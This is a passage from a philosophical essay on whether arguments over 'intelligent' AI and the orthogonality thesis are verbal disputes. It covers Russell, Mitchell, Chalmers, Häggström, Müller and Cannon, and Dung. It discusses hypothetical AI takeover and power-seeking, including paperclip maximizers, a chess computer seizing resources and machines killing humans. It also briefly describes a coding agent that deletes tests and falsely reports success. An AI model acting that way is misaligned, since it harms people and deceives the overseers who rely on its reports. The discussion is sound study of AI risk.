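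Mitchell can also say a good deal without the word. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a newspaper reply to Russell, Mitchell (2019) wrote that common sense, values and social judgement would hold a machine back in pursuing its objectives, and that "general intelligence cannot exist" without them. She doesn't treat this as a definition of general intelligence, though it could be one. She says she believes, but can't prove, that general intelligence is inseparable from our apparent shortcomings, such as emotions and irrational biases, and people don't usually say they can't prove a definition.

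In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) also offers evidence from research into embodied cognition, the theory that our thinking depends on our bodies, including perception, action and emotion. She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our objectives. In her Quanta column, she adds that a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing, because people couldn't easily insert them.

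Without the barred words, her claim is that nobody can build a machine that does everything people can do unless it also acquires common sense and values that would restrain it. Russell rejects this, so they disagree about machines, and one of them is wrong. Her evidence shows that these abilities occur together in humans, but not that they must in a machine. Russell points out that the usual learning algorithms accept any reward signal. This means engineers can train a system toward a strange goal, though it leaves open how capable such a system could become.

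This disagreement may not count as part of their original one under Chalmers's test. If Russell came to share Mitchell's view, he would presumably agree that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't burn up the universe for the sake of a simple task. But if Mitchell came to share Russell's, she might still refuse to call the machine intelligent because it lacked common sense, and the original dispute would remain. In slides for a talk, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers asks only that settling the new question would at least partly resolve the old dispute. That version works better for people who disagree partly about a word and partly about the world, as Russell and Mitchell seem to.

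They also disagreed about timing. Mitchell had written in 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Timing matters a great deal to a motion about the risks "of our time", and they can discuss it without using the word "intelligent". But it is separate from their dispute about how a truly intelligent machine would behave, because they could agree on a date and still disagree about the behavior.

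### What "understand" leaves open

Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we really mean. There may be another verbal dispute over "understand", so the procedure has to be repeated for that word.

Russell discusses a similar argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks no program could be smart enough to subvert human society, in pursuit of goals that people gave it, "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans". Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but that they are "none of its concern". If we remove the word "understanding", Brooks could be saying that the program would be able to predict people's suffering and protests, which Russell does not dispute, or that it would recognize them as a reason to stop, which Russell denies.

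A commenter on the listener's post makes the same distinction in Mitchell's case. The commenter finds it plausible that a very capable AI could infer what we mean from what we say, but doesn't think it follows that the AI would revise its basic goals to match. Similarly, people sometimes discover that their parents wanted them to have different goals, and keep their own.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) presents a version of the objection that depends heavily on a label, in which a system must share our common sense before it is "worthy of the title 'human-level'". The survey replies that some intelligent people largely lack common sense, ethics or goals that fit with everyone else's. This reply is more convincing about ethics than about common sense, because a good swindler robs his victims by understanding exactly what they want and what they think he is promising them.

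Mitchell herself has recommended something close to barring the word "understand". Her 2021 paper quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 advice on naming programs. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to show. He should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anybody that it carries out some part of understanding. McDermott was criticizing researchers for exaggerating what their programs could do, and Mitchell quotes him for the same purpose. His advice is just as useful to someone who argues that a machine would do what we want because it would understand us.

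### Three arguments about one sentence

Chalmers uses the argument over whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did to show that whether a dispute is merely verbal can depend on who is having it. After they stop saying "free will", some philosophers still disagree about whether such people would be morally responsible for their actions. Others agree that such people would be responsible to some degree, but not enough to deserve punishment, and disagree only about how much responsibility "free will" requires.

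Omar can likewise have three different arguments over the sentence "The paperclip maximizer is intelligent", depending on whom he argues with. In each, he uses "intelligent" in the instrumental sense, and both speakers stop using the words "intelligent", "smart", "rational", "wise" and "stupid".

When Omar argues with Ruth, they soon run out of things to disagree about. They agree that the machine will turn hospitals into paperclips, and that no number of paperclips is worth a hospital. Omar would switch the machine off himself if he could. Ruth considers saying that it has overlooked a fact or made a bad inference, but she doesn't believe that it has. Like Omar, she thinks that a machine could know everything, reason without error and still want nothing but paperclips. Finally she says that people should save their praise for things that deserve it. Omar may not accept this as a rule for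 choosing words, and settling the matter might end their argument about the machine. But they would only have settled how to use a word, as the two people arguing about Pluto did when they found out who the president was.

Removing the word barely changes Clara's claim, because she uses it as Omar does. She doubts that the machine would plan well. She says nobody could build a machine that wants only paperclips and can also outwit every engineer, lawyer and general who tries to stop it. It would have to know people very well to outwit them, and she thinks it could gain that knowledge only by living among them and coming to care about some of what they care about. Omar thinks somebody could build such a machine.

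Clara would change her mind if a machine with a single crude goal ran a large company successfully for several years. Omar would begin to doubt his view if every attempt to train such a machine produced either an incompetent machine or one with wider concerns. Their disagreement also meets both of Chalmers's conditions. Clara would call such a machine intelligent if she came to think it could plan well, and Omar would stop calling it intelligent if he came to think it couldn't.

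Clara could concede that such a machine is possible, just as it is possible to shuffle a pack of cards into perfect order, but argue that the methods people use will almost never produce one. This is close to Goertzel's forecast that capable machines would be unlikely to end up with silly goals. She and Omar would then agree that the paperclip maximizer would be intelligent if it existed, but they would still disagree about how worried to be.

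Omar's third argument is with Helen, who accepts all his predictions. She agrees that somebody could build the machine, that it would plan superbly and that it would never stop of its own accord. But she thinks it is making a mistake, like a person who adds up a column of figures wrongly. In her view, the suffering it causes is a reason to stop, whatever the machine wants, and an agent that reasoned perfectly would see this. Omar says the machine hasn't made a mistake, because it knows all about the suffering, but suffering doesn't affect the number of paperclips.

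They can't settle this by watching the machine, because they expect to see the same things. They have stated their disagreement without any of the five words, but they may mean different things by "reason". If Omar only means that stopping wouldn't serve the machine's goal, Helen agrees with him, and they may have no more to argue about than he and Ruth did. If he means that nothing could count in favour of stopping except what some agent wants, she thinks he is wrong, and it is hard to find plainer words for that disagreement.

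Their disagreement meets only one of Chalmers's two conditions. If Omar persuaded Helen that the machine makes no mistake, she would have no objection left to calling it intelligent. But if she persuaded him that it does make one, he could go on calling it intelligent, because all he requires is good planning. Bostrom took a similar position on Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. So Omar and Helen have found a real disagreement close to their original dispute, but it isn't part of that dispute in Chalmers's sense.

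Even if Helen persuaded Omar, they might still make different predictions about what the machine would do if somebody pointed out its mistake and it recognized the error. Helen might expect it to stop, just as most people correct a sum once they see the error. Omar might expect it to acknowledge the mistake and go on making paperclips, because it has no desire to put the mistake right.

People who argue about whether a goal-indifferent optimizer is intelligent could therefore be disagreeing about any of these four questions, none of which contains the word:

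1. Could there be a machine that plans better than people in nearly every field and never judges whether its final goal is worth reaching?
2. Would the very capable systems that people actually build tend to be like that?
3. Does a machine that pursues a worthless final goal make a mistake of reason, even if it plans flawlessly?
4. If it is a mistake and the machine came to see this, would it change its goal?

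## Fixing the meaning of "intelligent" each way

People who don't want to give up the word "intelligent" can split it into new terms, one for each proposed definition. Chalmers calls this the subscript gambit, and recommends it for arguments about what something is, such as free will or knowledge. The parties stop using the disputed word and check whether they still have a real disagreement that they can state in the new terms. Resolving that disagreement must also at least partly settle the original argument.

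In his example, one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. Chalmers calls the first ability freedom<sub>1</sub> and the second freedom<sub>2</sub>. The two may now disagree about whether anyone needs freedom<sub>2</sub> to be morally responsible, or whether freedom<sub>1</sub> is what we truly value. If so, they were arguing about more than a word. But they may find that they agree, for example that freedom<sub>1</sub> is somewhat valuable and brings a watered-down kind of responsibility, and that freedom<sub>2</sub> would be really valuable. In that case their argument was probably merely verbal.

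Neither of them has to find out what "freedom" means in ordinary English. In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), the philosopher Mark Balaguer points out that anyone who wants to learn about the solar system can set aside the word "planet" and define new terms.

Psychologists have done something similar with "smart". Keith Stanovich explains in Big Think's *Why do smart people do dumb things?* that if "stupid" means lacking intelligence, a smart person can't be stupid, but if it means tending to make poor decisions, smart people are often stupid. He calls the two traits "intelligence" and "rationality", and he and his colleagues built a test of rational thinking, with 20 subtests, that let them measure how closely the two are related. He reports that people with greater cognitive ability are less prone to most of the biases psychologists study, but no better at noticing their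 own biases. These findings don't follow from the definitions of the words. By "rationality" he means having accurate beliefs and getting what you most want, so his results don't show whether clever people choose better final goals.

### What each definition settles

We can treat the three senses of "intelligent" the same way, much as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use indices to distinguish two senses of the word. An instrumentally intelligent system plans well, a reflectively intelligent one can also revise its final goals, and an evaluatively intelligent one also recognizes and pursues the goals that deserve pursuit. "Powerful" in the table means very good at planning, whatever else the system can do.

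| If "intelligent" means | True by definition | Still open | What someone who warns of the risk must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrumentally intelligent | Intelligent systems are good at reaching their goals | Which final goals they can have, and which they tend to have | Some intelligent systems will have harmful goals |
| reflectively intelligent | Intelligent systems can examine and revise their final goals | Whether they will, and what they will change them to | Some powerful systems will have harmful goals because they can't revise them, or in spite of being able to |
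| evaluatively intelligent | Intelligent systems don't pursue worthless final goals | Whether powerful systems will be intelligent | Some powerful systems will be unintelligent and have harmful goals |

Whichever definition they use, people who warn of the risk must also show that nobody would manage to stop these systems.

The instrumental definition doesn't settle the objection that a truly intelligent agent wouldn't pursue a stupid final goal. Somebody could still argue that good planning leads to good conduct. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, describes a view of this kind and calls it the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a truly intelligent agent already thinks long-term, considers everyone its actions affect and avoids irreversible losses, because these all affect its ability to achieve any goal it is given. This claim about which habits are useful is probably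 partly true. But a paperclip maximizer would consider people only while they could help or hinder it.

The reflective definition guarantees that an intelligent system can revise its goals, but leaves open where the revisions would lead. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures a system's changing final goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere. If an objective morality compels every sufficiently intelligent agent, all the paths end at the goal that morality prescribes. Häggström, crediting the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds that the number of endpoints might fall between these extremes. The builders' main task would then be to start a system on a path to one of the better endpoints.

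Under the evaluative definition, the objection is true and the orthogonality thesis is false, and both results follow from the definition alone. But this doesn't mean that intelligent systems are safe for people. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once considered what would happen if the correct morality were to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. An evaluatively intelligent machine would, by definition, act on those reasons, and it would kill us all because human brains are far from the best arrangement.

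Most people will reply that such a goal doesn't deserve pursuit. They may well be right, but they are now arguing about ethics, because the definition doesn't explain what "deserve pursuit" means. Omar and Helen disagree about whether anything other than what some agent wants can be a reason to stop, and they could both adopt this definition and still disagree.

### A hundred systems

Suppose people build 100 systems that each plan far better than any human. Thirty pursue harmful goals that aren't worth pursuing. The other 70 soundly judge which goals are worth pursuing, pursue those, and harm nobody. Ninety systems, the 70 harmless ones and 20 of the harmful ones, can examine and revise their own final goals. Those 20 harmful systems have examined their goals and kept them.

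| Sense of "intelligent" | Intelligent systems | Dangerous and intelligent | Dangerous and unintelligent | All dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reflective | 90 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Evaluative | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The share of intelligent systems that are dangerous falls from 30% in the instrumental sense to about 22% in the reflective sense and zero in the evaluative sense. This looks like progress, but no machine has changed. The chance that a system picked at random is dangerous is

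P(intelligent) × P(dangerous, if intelligent) + P(unintelligent) × P(dangerous, if unintelligent).

In the evaluative sense, this is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. In the instrumental sense, every system is intelligent, so it is 1 × 0.3, also 0.3.

Suppose you live near one of these systems, and an expert who uses "intelligent" in the evaluative sense assures you that intelligent systems are never dangerous. You would still need to know whether the one near you is intelligent. A test of planning won't tell you, since all 100 systems would pass it, and a harmful system might plan well enough to imitate a harmless one. The expert's definition replaces the question "Are intelligent systems safe?" with "Will what we build be intelligent?", which is no easier to answer and may be harder because, as Chang notes, researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but at best a collection of cases for wisdom.

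A. J. Ayer (1956) described the same trade-off in *What is a Law of Nature?* Scientists could define a gram of hydrogen as containing a certain number of molecules. They could then be certain that no gram of hydrogen would ever contain a different number, but correspondingly less certain, in any given case, that they had a gram of hydrogen. The more people put into their definitions, Ayer wrote, "the more uncertain it becomes whether anything satisfies them".

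Ayer accepted that people can sometimes add to a definition. People once discovered that loadstones, which are naturally magnetic rocks, attract iron. Today we wouldn't call a rock a loadstone if it didn't. "Intelligent" might change in the same way. If every powerful system turned out to have worthwhile goals, people might gradually come to treat this as part of what the word means. But they would first have to learn from observation that the systems had such goals, just as they had to learn that loadstones attract iron.

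The psychologist Robert Sternberg has proposed definitions that come close to the evaluative sense. Sternberg (2005) said that an evaluation of intelligence should consider whether a person "has chosen a worthwhile set of goals" and has shown the skills and dispositions needed to achieve them. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he defines a kind of intelligence that serves a long-term common good, including the good of future generations. An employee who earns a promotion by inventing a profitable but polluting industrial process is not adaptively intelligent in this sense, though he has acted intelligently in his own interest.

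Sternberg then runs into the difficulty Ayer described. He writes that humans have degraded their environment so seriously that it is "at least somewhat challenging to ascertain why they consider themselves intelligent". If he is right, adaptively intelligent beings don't wreck their habitat, but ours is still in danger. However, he is writing mainly about what schools should teach and test, where a demanding standard that many people fail to meet is useful. He also gives his standard its own name, which prevents most of the confusion.

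### No true Scotsman and no true paperclip maximizer

In *Thinking about Thinking*, Antony Flew (1975) imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads about the crimes of a sex maniac in Sidcup, in England, and says, "No Scot would do such a thing!" The next week he reads about a Scot in Aberdeen whose behaviour was even more scandalous. He ought to withdraw his claim, or at least weaken it to one about most Scots. Instead he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

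One man from Aberdeen was enough to refute the chauvinist's original claim about people from Scotland, but nobody could refute his new one, because he will disqualify any counterexample. The objection about stupid goals can be protected from refutation in the same way. Somebody predicts that no intelligent machine will turn people into paperclips. When a machine does, he says that it wasn't truly intelligent. Yudkowsky lists this among the ways to avoid admitting that a paperclip maximizer is possible, and notes that people could say it even of a machine building Dyson spheres.

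The chauvinist's mistake is to make a claim in one sense of "intelligent" and defend it in another. Not everyone who says "truly intelligent" does this. Ruth has used the word in the evaluative sense all along, and never predicted that a powerful machine would behave well. Clara did make a prediction, but she has said what would change her mind. A simple precaution is to ask people beforehand what a machine would have to do for them to call it intelligent. If they say that it must design better factories than any engineer and win every negotiation, they can't later call it unintelligent because it does these things to make paperclips.

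People who defend the orthogonality thesis can use the same trick with the word "goal". The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't use its intelligence to get past its narrow view that only paperclips are valuable. Lindenfors suggested that it might conclude that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch to that. Häggström answered that this would contradict the assumption of the thought experiment. If the machine switched, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal and then pursuing that one.

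If we accept Häggström's reply, no machine could ever be a counterexample. Suppose a machine makes paperclips for ten years, then closes its factories and starts restoring wetlands. Lindenfors could say that it gave up its final goal, and Häggström that it never had the goal everyone thought it had, while both agree about everything the machine did. But the reply can't help people who live beside a running factory predict whether it will close unless Häggström can tell in advance which machines have the more flexible goal.

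Häggström accepts that a final goal can change. He describes a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. If the captive refuses to adopt this goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The captive works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström counts this as a real change of final goal, because the machine made it for the sake of paperclips. Lindenfors was asking about a change made because the new goal was better, which Häggström's reply rules out by definition.

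Later in the same paper, Häggström criticizes his own reply to Lindenfors. He considers the combined view that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that knows it must act on it. If this view were true, a superintelligence couldn't go on wanting only paperclips. He had assumed in his reply that it could, which was part of the theory he was defending, so he concedes that the reply "has a bit of circularity to it". He remains sceptical of the combined view, but his reply would only persuade someone who already agreed with him.

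Chang's defence of the distinction between intelligence and wisdom has a similar weakness. Chang argues that intelligence doesn't imply wisdom because, if it did, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and the thesis is true. But anyone who believes that intelligence implies wisdom will reject the thesis. Chang's better argument is that language models have become far more capable in three years, while faults such as flattering their users and making things up have persisted. This is evidence about machines, but three years is a short time, and making things up is often a failure to reach a goal rather than a sign of a bad one.

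The word "goal" can also make an agent's planning look better or worse than it is. Chang describes a coding agent told to clean up a software repository. It deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code, removes inconvenient files and reports success. It planned terribly if its goal was to leave its users with reliable software, but rather well if its goal was to make the repository look tidy. *The domain of orthogonality* makes a related point about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he couldn't plan flawlessly while ignoring Tuesdays.

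Anyone who is free to choose an agent's goal after seeing what it does can always describe it as an excellent planner. As with "intelligent", the remedy is to fix the meaning in advance: people should say what a system's goal is, and how they know, before it does anything surprising. If engineers could show that a machine's design contained nothing about worthier goals, and it still gave up making paperclips after thinking about ethics, Häggström could hardly say that it had been planning to give them up all along.

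### Whether the orthogonality thesis is trivial

If "intelligent" means good at reaching whatever goals one has, the orthogonality thesis still doesn't follow from the definition by itself. The definition mentions no particular goal, but it could still turn out that nothing with a certain goal can be very intelligent. Similarly, we define speed without mentioning any species, but this doesn't mean that there could be a snail as fast as a cheetah.

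Someone can therefore accept the instrumental definition and reject the thesis, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) does. It defines intelligence as the knowledge, rules of thumb and reasoning that agents use to achieve goals, while values determine which goals they pursue. Yet the paper calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Intelligence evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to value certain things, but it is less clear why it should limit a machine, which might learn whatever it needed to make paperclips.

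Yudkowsky writes that he means the thesis to be true in practice and "not true-by-definition". The weaker of its two forms says that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips effectively, because working out how to make them isn't an impossibly hard problem. This need not hold for every agent design. Yudkowsky mentions a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl that can only be made to care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. The weak form also doesn't cover goals that nobody could plan for, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

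The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as you could if aliens paid you enough. Yudkowsky describes two ways this could be false. The agent might stay devoted to paperclips only if some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might also make it worse at thinking about other things. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would have no such defect and could outwit it. Or an agent might have special trouble keeping its goal, or building successors that shared it, whenever the goal was anything other than being nice to all sapient life.

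The thesis could also be false in a way that leaves us worse off than if it were true. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals would survive reflection in a powerful system, and that these might not include goals friendly to humans. Intelligence and final goals would then be connected, contrary to the thesis.

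So the thesis isn't trivial in the instrumental sense, but its weak form may be too modest to matter much. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonality* (2016), Anton Geraschenko worried that people could read the thesis as "true-but-useless" when defending it and as "useful-but-implausible" when drawing conclusions from it, without noticing the switch. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible from the claim that dangerous pairings are reasonably likely, and from the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely unrelated. The post calls the first claim "trivially defensible" and says it has almost no practical relevance, but grants that it could be false, since we might one day discover some property of intelligence that determines motivation.

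The word "orthogonal" seems to cause some of the confusion, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". When the post's author asked people what the orthogonality thesis implied, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and the author admits that some people may have misread the question. Still, the results suggest that people who agree with the thesis don't all have the same claim in mind.

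"Almost no practical relevance" is a slight overstatement. If even the weak form of the thesis is true, we can't conclude that a machine's goals must be good just because it plans well, an inference some objectors do seem to make. But we can't infer from the thesis how many of the 100 systems will be harmful. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay than one with human-like values, which suggests that the number could be high. According to the forum post, though, hardly any software engineer wants to wipe out the world, and this might matter more than the difficulty of giving an AI human-like values.

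## Whether the argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for catastrophic risk uses one meaning of "intelligence" to show that a machine could escape human control, and another to show that it could have any goal. People who warn about paperclip maximizers also often accuse their critics of changing the meaning of "intelligent".

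An argument that uses a word in two senses in this way commits the fallacy of equivocation. One example is the argument that mice eat grain and this computer came with a mouse, so this computer came with something that eats grain. Both premises are true only if "mouse" means an animal in the first and a pointing device in the second. If the word has one meaning throughout, the conclusion follows but one premise is false.

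### The argument and the dilemma

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument from two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

These are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. "The singularity" is the point at which AI becomes superintelligent. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind it in 1965. A machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design an even better one.

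Müller and Cannon's complaint isn't that either premise is false. They think both are true if we read them charitably, but that the charitable readings differ. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so the singularity claim seems to be about minds like ours with more ability. They call this general intelligence, and they take it to include reflecting on one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in the instrumental sense. With a subscript for each meaning, the argument becomes:

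1. Superintelligent<sub>g</sub> AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence<sub>i</sub> can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent<sub>g,i</sub> AI poses an existential risk.

The conclusion no longer follows. One might reply that a generally intelligent machine is also instrumentally intelligent, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it too. They answer that the thesis would then cover only part of its intelligence. They are right about the logic, because the other part might still restrict the machine's goals. Similarly, someone who knows no French can type at any speed, but a secretary who types fast and translates from French must know some French.

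The obvious way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn. If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible. People sometimes question their goals, often because two of them conflict. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide it was a waste of their life and take up something else, and a mind that greatly surpassed ours should be able to do the same.

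Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Superhuman machines of this kind already exist. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero are better at Go than any human, and nobody expects them to take over the world. Müller and Cannon therefore doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for a machine to escape human control.

### Leaving the chessboard

A chess program chooses excellent moves but has no information about the world outside the board. Müller and Cannon say that it can't step out of its frame, meaning the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. They contrast it with a chess computer that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined in 2014, which has the goal of maximizing its chess performance. Omohundro's computer works out that it will do better with more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival. It might also study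 its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest way to achieve its goal is to kill all humans. This computer is dangerous because it can think about things other than chess moves.

People change frames easily. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

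Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because changes on the battlefield alter what matters. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, a machine would have to think like the general to become an existential risk. They ask why a machine that can realize that its electricity supply is relevant to winning at chess should stop before it realizes that it ought to reflect on whether to win at chess. They write that the line between these two realizations "seems to be arbitrary."

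The general seems to me a better example for their opponents—

she gives up a battle for the sake of the war, much as a paperclip maximizer might close one factory in order to open two others. She could command brilliantly for years without asking whether her country ought to be fighting. The line between her plans and her final goal isn't arbitrary either. Thinking again about the battle helps her to win the war, and thinking again about whether to win the war usually doesn't.

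The adult at the chessboard lets the child win because of something the adult already cared about. Another parent, who wanted the child to learn to lose gracefully, might look just as far beyond the game and decide to play to win.

### What AlphaGo+++ could think

Müller and Cannon then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved AlphaGo that is superintelligent in the instrumental sense and wants to win at Go. They list 14 thoughts and say that, on the usual picture of the danger, the machine could have only the first four:

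- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if somebody turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances of achieving its goals.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

Six of the other ten thoughts the machine supposedly can't have are about ethics: that it is responsible for its actions, that superior play is more honourable than bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt, that killing all humans has negative utility, and that world domination might involve suffering and violations of rights. The remaining four are more general: that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, that some goals are better than others, that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that maximal overall utility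 is better than minimal.

It would be strange if a machine could plan a bank robbery but couldn't understand that stabbing hurts. Several of the thoughts it supposedly can't have would even help it win. To dominate the world, it must predict who will resist, and people resist partly because domination makes them suffer. It also needs to know how people regard promises, because an opponent it bribes to lose might take the bribe and play to win anyway.

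But people who warn of the danger don't have to say that any of these thoughts is beyond the machine. Häggström points out that "accessible", the word Müller and Cannon use for thoughts the machine can have, is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can by definition consider whatever people can, so all 14 thoughts are at least weakly accessible to it.

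Strong accessibility is more complicated, because intelligence helps us reject false claims as well as accept true ones. Häggström adds the example of the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. A small child might believe this, but an astronomer knows too much to do so. Greater intelligence therefore makes the thought less strongly accessible. If AlphaGo+++ can't conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, that may be because the claim is false.

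This sounds monstrous, but it depends on what "utility" means. Häggström says that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means winning fewer games. The thought on the list concerns killing all humans when everything else is equal, including the number of games won, so for the machine the utility of doing so is exactly zero.

Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that they meant something about the victims. Häggström therefore tries two other readings, that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, and that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could work out that either claim was true and still kill everyone, because its only goals concern Go. This would not hold if there were a compelling objective morality, which Häggström doubts but doesn't rule out.

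The thought about stabbing combines a fact with a recommendation. AlphaGo+++ would have to accept that stabbing hurts, since it couldn't predict people otherwise, but it could accept this without concluding that it shouldn't stab anyone.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals by reflecting on them. They find all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström answers each separately.

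| What might happen | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The machine can't reflect on its goals | No. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It will probably reflect on its instrumental goals. How often it reflects on its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises its final goal | Nearly right. It would judge a new goal by its current one, and would seldom have a reason to switch |
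| It revises its final goal but doesn't act on the new one | No. A machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

The rare exceptions include the captive paperclip maximizer that changes its goal because a stronger machine has threatened it. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström discuss such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They conclude that the cases refute only a strong form of the thesis, according to which more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases are consistent with a weaker form, according to which each goal can go with each level of intelligence in at least some environments.

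Müller and Cannon's observation about people shows that reflection can change a mind's goals. To refute the orthogonality thesis, they would have to show that reflection always changes a mind's goals, and always leads away from goals like making paperclips. Human beings are poor evidence for that, because two clever nationalists from rival countries might reflect all their lives and only become better at defending their own side.

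Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. We don't know clearly what we want, so we try one aim after another until something suits us, whereas a paperclip maximizer knows exactly what it wants. He thinks one of the closest human approximations to its dedication is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for heroin. The comparison isn't perfect, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't regret wanting paperclips.

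He also makes a bolder claim, that all intelligence is instrumental because every part of it serves some goal or other. The argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on this. Perhaps some people have a talent for seeing what is worth wanting, which helps them to live well but would be of little use to a machine that makes paperclips. The argument depends on whether the abilities that would make a machine dangerous can serve its goal, and those used for bribery, self-preservation and world domination plainly can.

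### Understanding morality without caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in *Analysis* in 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, and it does not cover whether intelligence is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might therefore reason very well about ethics without wanting to act on its conclusions, like the machine that wrote a book on ethics for the sake of paperclips. In a summary of the article, Dung illustrates why a superintelligence would keep its goal by comparing it to a football player who wants his team to win and who might join the other side if he stopped wanting that.

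People seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. The first is that our real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to believe of someone who goes on hunger strike for a political cause. The second is that machines may differ from us, because their training may fix their final goals by a process that doesn't depend on their reasoning. This is more convincing, and it is enough to support the orthogonality thesis.

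Müller and Cannon anticipated part of this reply. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, which is a serious question. They also ask whether a superintelligence could have no motivation, and whether it would then be dangerous, but this is beside the point because a paperclip maximizer without moral motivation is still strongly motivated to make paperclips. They add that anyone who relies on this reply no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But a machine that understands morality perfectly and still makes paperclips is an instance of that thesis.

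They also consider whether relativism could rescue the argument. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't show a machine that its goal is bad. They object that a relativist can call human extinction a "risk" only according to his own ethics, and can't discuss it with anyone whose ethics are different. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man", since he doubts that there are objective moral truths and still argues about ethics almost every day. People who fear the machine also don't have to be relativists, because they can believe that paperclips are objectively worthless and that a machine might pursue them anyway.

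Müller distinguishes real goals from "as-if" goals in the slides for a later talk, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition* (2022). An agent with a real goal is aware of it and aims for it, and the goal has subjective value for the agent. A self-driving car that turns right at a traffic light has only an as-if goal. By this standard, a paperclip maximizer might have no real goals. But the car still turns right, and a machine with only the as-if goal of making paperclips would still take our steel to make them.

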